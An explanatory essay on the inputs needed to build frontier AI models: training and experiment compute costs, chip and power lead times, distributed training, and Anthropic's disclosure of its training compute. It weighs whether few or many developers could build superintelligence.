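# How hard it is to build frontier AI, and what limits who could build superintelligence

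## What it takes to build a frontier model, and the dispute over how hard it is

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models. Most are large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, answer questions, program and carry out tasks on a computer. Superintelligence (ASI) would be an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that early versions might be only a couple of years away (Padmanabhan, *‘India well positioned to lead and shape AI’, says Sam Altman*, 2026).

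People who follow the field disagree about how hard frontier models are to build. Some think the recipe is simple and mostly public, so a competent team with a moderate budget will eventually build one. Others think the need for computing power, data or scarce skill prevents all but a few developers from doing so. The difficulty affects whether a few governments could control the technology and whether a company that leads today can expect to stay ahead.

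### How developers make a frontier model

A developer first collects web pages, books and computer code, removes duplicates and junk, and splits the rest into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes and generates. A modern training set contains trillions of tokens.

Researchers then run experiments for as long as the company is in business. They train many small models to find out which mixture of data, which design and which settings work best. They can learn about large models from small ones because of scaling laws, which are empirical formulas relating a model's prediction error to the resources used to train it. A simple one is L = E + k/C^α, where L is the error, C is the computing power used for training, E is the error that no amount of computing power can remove, and k and α are constants that researchers fit to their small runs. If α is 0.05, for example, ten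 times the computing power cuts the removable part of the error by about 11 per cent, and cutting the remainder by another 11 per cent takes a further tenfold increase. Experiment compute is the computing power used for research, excluding the final training run that produces a released model. AI companies spend more on experiments than on final runs, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

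The final training run begins with pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, and an optimisation procedure adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the correct token slightly more likely. This repeats across the whole training set. Developers measure the computation in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and a common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in roughly 17 days. Real models take similar amounts of computation. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that startled investors in early 2025.

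A model that has only been pretrained continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or software repairs, a checker scores each attempt, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after pretraining, such as letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Larger pretraining runs also continued to help.

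Finally, developers test the model for dangerous abilities and for general capability. They measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, but any one benchmark covers a narrow range and becomes useless once models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), to compare models from different years.

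Building a frontier model takes compute (chips, and the data centres and electricity to run them), data, methods, people and money. Some methods appear in published papers. Others are techniques and practices that one company has and others lack, which people in the industry call "secret sauce". Skilled staff also bring tacit knowledge, which is know-how gained from practice and not written down. Money buys most of the other inputs. Shaastra, a science magazine from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, puts the cost of training some frontier models at more than $1 billion.

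A newcomer does not have to do all of this from scratch. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and build on them. A newcomer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation.

### The argument that it is not so hard

The argument that many actors will be able to build superintelligence rests on three claims: developers publish their methods or the methods leak, a competent team can carry them out, and the compute that a given capability requires keeps falling.

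These claims can be true or false independently. For example, a method may leak to a team that lacks the practical experience to use it. The claim about falling compute depends on algorithmic progress, which means improvements in methods or data that reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. For a newcomer, the relevant measure is catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached.

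In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document inside the company that became the best-known statement of the case (Fortune, 2023). It was titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI". A moat is investors' slang for a lasting advantage over competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis but said they disagreed with it.

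Sernau was writing soon after the parameters of Meta's language model LLaMA leaked, which happened within a week of its announcement on 24 February 2023. Hobbyists and university groups quickly began to modify the model, mostly by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small correction to them. For a layer that is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, LoRA learns two thin tables, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product is the correction. The two tables hold 65,536 numbers in total, compared with nearly 17 million in the original. Sernau listed the results: a version that one programmer could tune within hours on a single consumer graphics card, a chatbot named Vicuna trained for $300, and another named Koala trained for $100, which users liked at least as well as ChatGPT in more than half of comparisons. He concluded that the barrier to entry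 had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". He also thought secrecy was futile, because researchers regularly left Google for other companies and took what they knew with them.

The $100 paid only for the last step, since nearly all of these projects began from parameters that Meta had paid to pretrain. Sernau himself called retraining from scratch "the hard path" and advised Google to do less of it. The clearest exception in his account was the chip company Cerebras, which trained its own models using the design of GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020. The measurements of quality were also weak. They came largely from people's preferences between chat replies, and Sernau described the evaluation behind Vicuna as suspect. His evidence showed that a capable model is cheap to adapt once its parameters are available, but not that one is cheap to make. He also forecast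 that open models would eventually overtake OpenAI's, but three years later Epoch AI found them still trailing the frontier by a roughly constant lag.

John Carmack, the programmer behind the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, made a stronger claim about a more ambitious goal. He had founded a company to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can learn any intellectual task a human can, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In an early 2023 interview, Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he predicted that the programming for AGI would be "something that one person could write", with a few tens of thousands of lines of code, compared with 20 to 30 million for the Chrome web browser. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information, and by his estimate about 40 megabytes of it specifies the brain, so he reasoned that the instructions for building an intelligent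 being cannot be very long. He added that the core logic of systems such as GPT-3 already fitted into thousands of lines.

Carmack's own experience also gave some support to the claim that methods spread. When he asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, what to read, Sutskever gave him a list of about 40 papers and told him they covered 90 per cent of what mattered. Carmack said the large companies could reproduce one another's work within a couple of months because they all hired from the same pool of academics. He expected sufficient hardware to be reasonably common within a decade.

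But a short program can still be hard to find. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to arrive at those 40 megabytes, and Carmack thought that AGI was still about half a dozen insights away and that nobody knew what they were. A short program may also need a lot of hardware. In August 2022, on the Lex Fridman Podcast's *John Carmack*, he said that a thief who carried off the secret of AGI on a thumb drive would still have to build the right data centre, with thousands of processors, which would take years. He told Dallas Innovates that it would be "incredibly hubristic" to be confident of beating OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. By 2025 he was teaching a robot to play a real Atari console and still described the fundamental problems as unsolved, according to a summary of his talk in Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025).

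### The argument that few can compete

Altman made the bluntest statement on the other side during a visit to India in June 2023. The investor Rajan Anandan asked him how a team from India might build a substantial foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which others build products. "It's totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models," Altman replied, as quoted by Padmanabhan. He told them not to try, and then, according to Zee News, that it was their job to try anyway. After an outcry, he explained that the question had been about a budget of $10 million, The Free Press Journal reported.

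Altman's remark is a fairly modest claim about money when the budget is included, and he has since softened it. Back in India in February 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's success, he still said that staying at the frontier of pretrained models was expensive, according to Storyboard18. But in the same exchange he said that distillation had led to great progress in small models, and that training small reasoning models was "doable", though not cheap. A year later he described Chinese companies as "near the frontier" in some areas, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’* (2026).

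Altman also had a reason to discourage new competitors. In October 2022 he proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a model of roughly GPT-3's ability for anyone to run at home, before a competitor did. One benefit, he wrote, was that this "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". The email surfaced in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduced the passage. Altman's interest does not make his 2023 answer wrong, but it does make the answer weak evidence about whether new rivals stood a chance.

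Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, rejected Sernau's conclusions in July 2023 but admitted he had not read the document closely, as The Verge reported in *That Google memo about having “no moat” in AI was real*. He gave no detailed rebuttal.

In April 2026, Epoch AI made a fuller argument that compute is "the biggest factor" in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that efficiency probably cannot make up for having ten times less of it. Epoch accepts much of what Sernau and Carmack believed, including that methods spread. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some of them with several times less training compute. But Epoch argues that if a more efficient method reaches everyone, a company with ten times the chips can use it too and keep its tenfold advantage. Epoch also acknowledges that the evidence is limited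 and that a large algorithmic breakthrough could overturn its conclusion.

The leading developers are acting as though compute will be decisive. Bengio and colleagues count hundreds of billions of dollars in announced data centre investment, which they describe as a bet that computing power will remain important. They think shortages of data or energy could still slow progress, so the spending shows what the companies believe but is weaker evidence that they are right.

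### Three tasks that the dispute runs together

Sernau was talking about people adapting a good existing model, Altman about trying to rival the leader with $10 million, and Carmack about building a machine that nobody yet knew how to build. Claims about how hard AI is to build are easier to judge when it is clear which of these three tasks they concern.

One task is to reproduce last year's best model, which is a fixed target. The builder knows that the capability is attainable, can study any papers and open-weight models released since, can train on the outputs of stronger models, and benefits from a year of catch-up progress.

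Matching today's best model is harder because the leading company keeps making progress. Epoch AI points out that even a company that understood a rival's methods on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, while the rival got further ahead. The leader can also keep its strongest model to itself or sell it only to chosen customers, which leaves others with less to copy.

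Building the first superintelligence differs from catching up because there is no earlier system to imitate or distil and no proof that any particular approach works. The first developer has to pay for the experiments that fail. Catch-up progress measures how costs fall after someone has succeeded, so even a very fast rate does not show what the first success would cost.

The claims that methods leak, that competent teams can use them and that compute requirements fall are all about capabilities that somebody already has. Even if all three are true and many actors could eventually build superintelligence, only a few may have a chance of building it first. The time between the first builder and the rest would then matter a great deal, and it could differ from the lags of the past few years. Epoch AI notes that frontier companies can run more copies of the best AI systems on their own research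 than their competitors can, which might widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

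## Computing power for the final training run

Anyone can estimate the price of a final training run from a few numbers, starting with the rule of thumb for pretraining compute:

FLOP = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more per parameter. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters count.

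The cost of renting chips for the run is:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Chip speed is the maximum number of operations per second, utilisation is the fraction of that maximum the run achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 80 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, at 35 per cent utilisation. The H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so at that utilisation it completes about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, the run costs $120–240 million. Finishing in 100 days takes about 33,000 chips.

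The cost of the final training run depends on the precision of the numbers used and the price of renting chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, twice the 16-bit figure. A developer that can train with 8-bit numbers without harming the model could therefore cut the cost by up to half. One-year H100 rentals fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, and a survey in August 2025 found a price of $1.30 on longer contracts. Prices for AI chips then rose by about 30 per cent in 2026.

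At these prices, the same formulas give between 4 and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the $10 million in Altman's remark about competing. That is about what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek-R1 used. Spending the whole budget on this computing power would leave nothing for staff, data, failed runs or experiments.

### How the cost has grown

The International AI Safety Report put the growth in training costs at about 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $100 million to about $1.2 billion in two years. Compute has grown faster than cost because chips keep improving. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The same essay put the cost of training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million.

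However, the largest training runs have not always produced the best models. In the two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that but did not clearly outperform its rivals. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI explained this by the arrival of reasoning models, which OpenAI and others train with much more effective reinforcement learning. As a rough illustration, it supposed that OpenAI spent $200 million on pretraining GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new techniques, OpenAI could get the same overall performance from $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Scores on Anthropic's own capability index fit this explanation. The reasoning model o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although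 GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

Epoch AI expected the savings to be temporary because developers were rapidly increasing post-training compute, by one estimate tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would soon make up much of total training compute, and further gains would again require larger runs.

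The leading companies keep their training compute secret, so it is hard to count how many developers have trained a model with more than a given amount. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP, which costs only $12–24 million in the example above. Counts above 10²⁶ FLOP are much less certain because they depend on outside estimates for a few companies' models. In December 2026 one of those companies said the estimates for its models had been too high.

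### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 4 December 2026 that people generally overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that some took considerably less (reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). The same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss (the error a model makes when predicting text) in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

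McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes post-training, according to LessWrong user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. A figure for pretraining alone could have left out a large amount of reinforcement learning. At the prices in the worked example, the whole final run for most of these models would therefore have cost less than $240 million.

The word "most" allows exceptions, which Anthropic did not name. Its recent models, from smallest to largest, are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Fable and the related Mythos models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 too. He thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than that, and possibly Opus 5.0 did too. If he is right, the exceptions include Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released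 by then.

Nesov first guessed that Anthropic trained the Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which corresponds to 650 billion active parameters and 78 trillion tokens (120 per active parameter). He now guesses 450 billion active parameters and 27 trillion tokens (60 per active parameter), for which the formula gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a quarter of the earlier total. His estimate of the hardware fell only by half, from the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, because he now assumes that Anthropic used 16-bit numbers, which the chips process at half the speed.

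These estimates are still guesses. Nesov infers the size of a model partly from the profit Anthropic makes on running it, so several combinations of size, precision and utilisation can fit the same evidence. But the revision shows how far a careful outside estimate can be from the truth. Any trend line that includes such estimates has the same weakness.

Kaplan attributed the low figures to rapid algorithmic progress, which he said had been the main source of recent gains in capabilities. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in any single run, even if it put no limits on the pace of its internal research. He added that compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, as the Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

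A newcomer might have to spend more than these models' developers did to match them. McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so a developer without its methods would need more compute. The total for a small model can also leave out the compute for a large model that helped train it. Nesov suggested that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from a larger Mythos model. A year earlier, Epoch AI had noted that if a large model generates training data for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute for both.

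The disclosure also covers only released models. By November 2026 Anthropic had two stronger, unreleased models. The newer one scored 186.3 on the company's capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, and Anthropic has not said how much compute it used to train it. Nesov expects the company's next large pretraining run, which it has postponed to January 2027, to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would cost $1.8–3.6 billion at the prices in the worked example, although newer chips should make it cheaper.

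Anthropic had a policy reason to publish these figures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP as the threshold for frontier models, so a law that relied on this number alone would miss some very capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for models from large developers. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, and he acknowledged that revealing the figures put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Both points make it less likely that he understated the numbers to gain an advantage.

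backslashN thought the news was bad for proposed international agreements that would control AI by monitoring large clusters of chips, since smaller and unmonitored clusters might be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the methods discovered since then have tripled efficiency, a developer that has those methods would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2.

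### What money cannot buy quickly

A developer with $240 million still has to find 33,000 chips in one place, with the power to run them. How long that takes depends on how much compute the developer wants. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated lead times for different levels of total investment in compute, which covers all the compute a company uses, not just one training run.

| Total investment in compute | What the developer has to do | Lead time |
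|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Pay for a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips at a few days' notice. A thousand H100s running for two months provide on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP. Those chips would need about nine years to provide 10²⁶ FLOP, so a run of that size requires many more chips, obtained through a negotiated contract or a purchase. Meta took six months to expand one of its clusters by 10,000 chips.

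The chips also need electricity. According to Epoch AI, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so 33,000 H100s need about 48 megawatts before cooling. An existing data centre can supply that much. OpenAI reported 1,900 megawatts across all its data centres at the end of 2025. A newcomer that wanted that much power would have to wait for new buildings and probably new power plants. The largest American power plants have taken two to six years to build.

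Construction times vary widely. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes one to two years. Meta expects its Hyperion site, which will draw more than 1,500 megawatts, to take four or five years.

Further growth depends on the factories that make the chips. Most of their specialised equipment comes from the Dutch company ASML, which takes 12 to 18 months to deliver it. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made between one and two million H100s in 2024, while an investment of $300 billion might require tens or hundreds of millions of chips. American export rules are another obstacle for Chinese developers.

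Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. If OpenAI's spending kept growing at its recent rate, the company would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the accumulated delays would postpone the cluster to about 2035. Epoch acknowledged that governments or investors in a hurry could shorten the delays, for example by applying for permits before the funding is complete.

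Lead times therefore matter less for reproducing an existing model than for overtaking the leaders. A well-funded company could arrange a 10²⁶ FLOP run within months, but it would need years to get as much compute as OpenAI, which would be expanding in the meantime.

### How much capacity there is to rent

A newcomer can rent chips instead of owning them. Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies. According to its ownership data, five American companies with enormous data centres (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Most of them rent part of it to outside customers.

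Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. By then, manufacturers had sold chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation.

Epoch AI later refined the figures for individual companies. Its central estimates, in H100 equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic and 1 million for Meta's laboratory. With 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI, the total is about 6.2 million. That is 39 per cent of the operating chips if there were 16 million, or slightly more than half if there were 12 million. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use AI chips to select advertisements and recommend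 content.

A 10²⁶ FLOP run uses 33,000 chips, only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the world's operating total. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could in principle have supplied the run's 80 million chip-hours in two days. The leading companies use the rest of their chips for experiments and for serving customers.

Smaller AI companies and firms running advertising systems, image generators and robotics projects also use chips, so a newcomer has to outbid them for the capacity that the leading laboratories don't use. Rental prices rose by roughly 30 per cent during 2026, which suggests that spare capacity was scarce.

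Recent contracts show that developers who can pay can get large blocks of chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of its successor, Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The forecasting company FutureSearch noted that Reflection AI, a much younger developer, signed a contract with xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in June 2026 for $150 million a month. One month's payment is within the $120–240 million range for a 10²⁶ FLOP run, but the contract lasts through 2029 and totals roughly $6 billion. A newcomer may therefore have to commit far more than the price of one run to get the chips for it.

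Capacity could also become harder to rent. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. Epoch AI calculated that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the total and these growth rates continued, they would have about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five. Epoch presented this as an illustration and doubted that such growth could last. Worldwide spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and once the leaders had absorbed the spare capacity, spending would have to more than double annually for their compute to keep quadrupling.

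### Training across many small sites

A group that cannot rent one large cluster could try to combine many small ones, but the clusters would have to exchange large amounts of data. In ordinary training, the chips share their proposed adjustments to the parameters after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, this means about 200 gigabytes per step. Sending that over a connection of one gigabit per second would take almost half an hour, and a training run has many thousands of steps.

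In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a training method that reduces how much data sites must exchange. Each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, and the sites then combine their accumulated changes. In experiments with eight groups of chips, DiLoCo matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication.

Larger projects have since used related methods to train models over the internet. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect used machines on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10²² FLOP. Covenant-72B, which its developers described in March 2026, has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 used less than a year and a half earlier, but still about 1/200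 of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Renting H100s in a single data centre for a training run the size of Covenant-72B's would cost about $1 million at most of the prices in the worked example. Distributed training is therefore not yet a cheaper way to reach the frontier. It is more useful to people who cannot get a large cluster or who want to avoid the attention a large cluster would attract.

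## Computing power for experiments

A developer that has rented 33,000 chips for 100 days can waste the whole run on one bad choice of design, data or settings, so it tests those choices first. Epoch AI has estimates for three companies, which spent three to nine times as much on other research as on their final training runs.

### What happens before a final run

Researchers first test most ideas on small models that train in hours or days. A researcher changes one thing, such as the order of the training data, trains one model with the change and one without it, and compares their errors. Researchers then try promising changes at several larger sizes and use scaling laws to predict how they will perform in the final run. Kaplan calls pretraining loss "an excellent research tool" partly because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Developers often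 rehearse the final run with smaller "derisking runs".

Companies also use research chips to run existing models that generate synthetic data, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, for training later models. They use some of the chips for large training runs that fail or produce models they never release.

A model with a modest final training run can still be expensive to develop. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute once experiments are included. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D), which covers both experiments and final runs, in 2024, and was projected to spend $9 billion in 2025.

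### Why a method needs testing again on larger models

A method that improves a small model can make a large one worse. In the scaling law L = E + k/C^α, a new method might lower k, which reduces the error, but also lower α, so that the error falls more slowly as compute grows. Suppose that in a test at 10²⁰ FLOP the new method cuts the removable part of the error by 3 per cent, but its α is 0.045 where the old method's is 0.05. The new method's removable error, divided by the old method's, is then:

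0.97 × (C ÷ 10²⁰)^0.005

At 10²⁰ FLOP the new method looks valuable, because the old one would need 1.8 times as much compute to match it. The advantage shrinks to 0.7 per cent at 10²² FLOP and disappears beyond about 4 × 10²² FLOP. At 10²⁶ FLOP the new method's removable error is 4 per cent higher, and the old method would reach the same result with less than half the compute.

Repeating the comparison at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP would expose the problem. At the rental prices used for the final run, one run of 10²² FLOP costs $12,000–24,000. But a developer needs many runs, because it has many ideas to check and methods that work separately may not work together. The last test runs also need to be fairly close in size to the final run, and one of 10²⁵ FLOP costs $12–24 million.

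Some problems do not appear in small experiments. Training may become unstable only above a certain model size, and software that works on a hundred chips may fail on thirty thousand. In reinforcement learning, a small model may fail nearly every task and so earn almost no rewards to learn from. Pretraining loss does not help there because it measures the model before reinforcement learning begins. Compute therefore limits how much use a company can make of its researchers' ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that those ideas also limit how much use the company can make of its compute.

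### How much of the research budget goes to final runs

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), had to publish their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses those disclosures to extend Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

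For each model the two companies released, Denain and Wu took the training FLOP from Epoch's database, or estimated a range where the company had disclosed too little. They converted FLOP to dollars with the cost formula for final runs, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and 15 to 35 per cent utilisation in pretraining. Because companies pay for research some months before a model appears, Denain and Wu compared each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values to see how much the result could vary.

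| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

The OpenAI figures come from journalists' reports on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI had spread the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion for research. The share for final runs would be about 8 per cent if it had assumed three years, and about 12 per cent if it had assumed no spreading.

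Most of the roughly $0.5 billion spent on final training runs probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Sixty thousand chips running for 120 days at $2.25 an hour each would cost about $390 million. Even at the top of every range, the cost would be $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the R&D total.

The Chinese figures also have weaknesses. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 per cent of MiniMax's estimated training compute, and Denain and Wu could only estimate its cost at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2 per cent, but that is too low because the calculation removes Hailuo's final runs and leaves in the experiments that led to them. Z.ai's total covers only fees to outside computing providers, so its true research bill was larger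 and its share for final runs may be below 12 per cent. Denain and Wu also give two ranges for utilisation in reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The lower range would raise the estimated cost of final runs.

All of these percentages are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs crash and researchers stop to find bugs. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

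The finding that final training runs take a minority of the budget looks solid for these three companies, but the differences between them are much less certain.

### What a follower could save

If a rival had somehow known everything that OpenAI's experiments in 2024 revealed, it could in principle have made the same models for about $0.5 billion instead of $5 billion. In practice a follower would have to repeat some of the work. Its cost as a fraction of the leader's would be:

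f + r × (1 − f)

Here f is the share of the leader's budget that went to final runs, and r is the fraction of the leader's other research spending that the follower has to repeat. With f at 10 per cent, a follower that repeats nothing pays 10 per cent of the leader's bill, one that repeats a quarter pays about 33 per cent, and one that repeats half pays 55 per cent. Some repetition is hard to avoid, because the follower has to adapt the methods to its own chips and data, and has to generate synthetic data even if it knows exactly how the leader made it.

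If followers skip most of the experiments, they should use a larger share of their research compute for final runs than the leader does. MiniMax fits this prediction, since its ratio of other research compute to final-run compute was a little over a third of OpenAI's. It may also have had unusual help, since Anthropic accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models.

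Z.ai does not fit this pattern. It was well behind the frontier and could read the same papers as everyone else, but its ratio of spending on other research to spending on final training runs was still about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and has wide margins of error. The result for Z.ai could also depend heavily on the delay they assumed between spending and release. Another Epoch breakdown puts Z.ai's R&D compute spending at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which is most of the $216 million for the whole year if the two figures are comparable.

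The ratio is also an imperfect measure of how much a follower saves. Z.ai's total spending on research compute was about 4 per cent of OpenAI's, so it clearly did not repeat most of OpenAI's experiments. It may have learned the basic recipe cheaply and spent the savings on its own ideas. But a 90 per cent saving is the theoretical maximum, and neither company's accounts show a saving close to that.

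These ratios give a rough compute budget for a newcomer planning a final training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which costs $120–240 million. If the newcomer spent as much on experiments for each dollar of final training as MiniMax did, its total compute bill would be about $0.5–1.1 billion. At Z.ai's ratio, it would be $1–2 billion. The ratios might not hold at this scale, because both companies' final runs were far smaller.

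### How much compute it takes to invent a method

A developer that wants to lead has to find new methods as well as apply known ones. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured how much compute past inventions had needed. He started with Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two capable open-weight models with detailed technical reports, and listed 36 pretraining innovations that went into them or their predecessors. For each innovation, he went back to the paper that introduced it, added up the FLOP used to train every model in its experiments, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

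Many of the inventions needed very little computing power. The experiments for the transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. One H100 could do the same amount of computation in 32 hours, for less than $100. FlashAttention, a faster way to compute a central step in the transformer, took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost roughly $750–1,500 at the same prices.

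Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop, often because they produce mathematically identical results more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require a full training run. Developing such innovations can still require a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a method for dividing training among many chips, used almost no operations by Barnett's count, but its developers tested it on hardware about as fast as 50 H100s combined.

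Barnett then found that about half of these innovations would have been possible under a legal cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. About half would also have been possible for researchers with no more than eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls probably leave rival countries with enough chips for this kind of research. Barnett reached this conclusion even though he favours slower AI development, and he recommends combining caps with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

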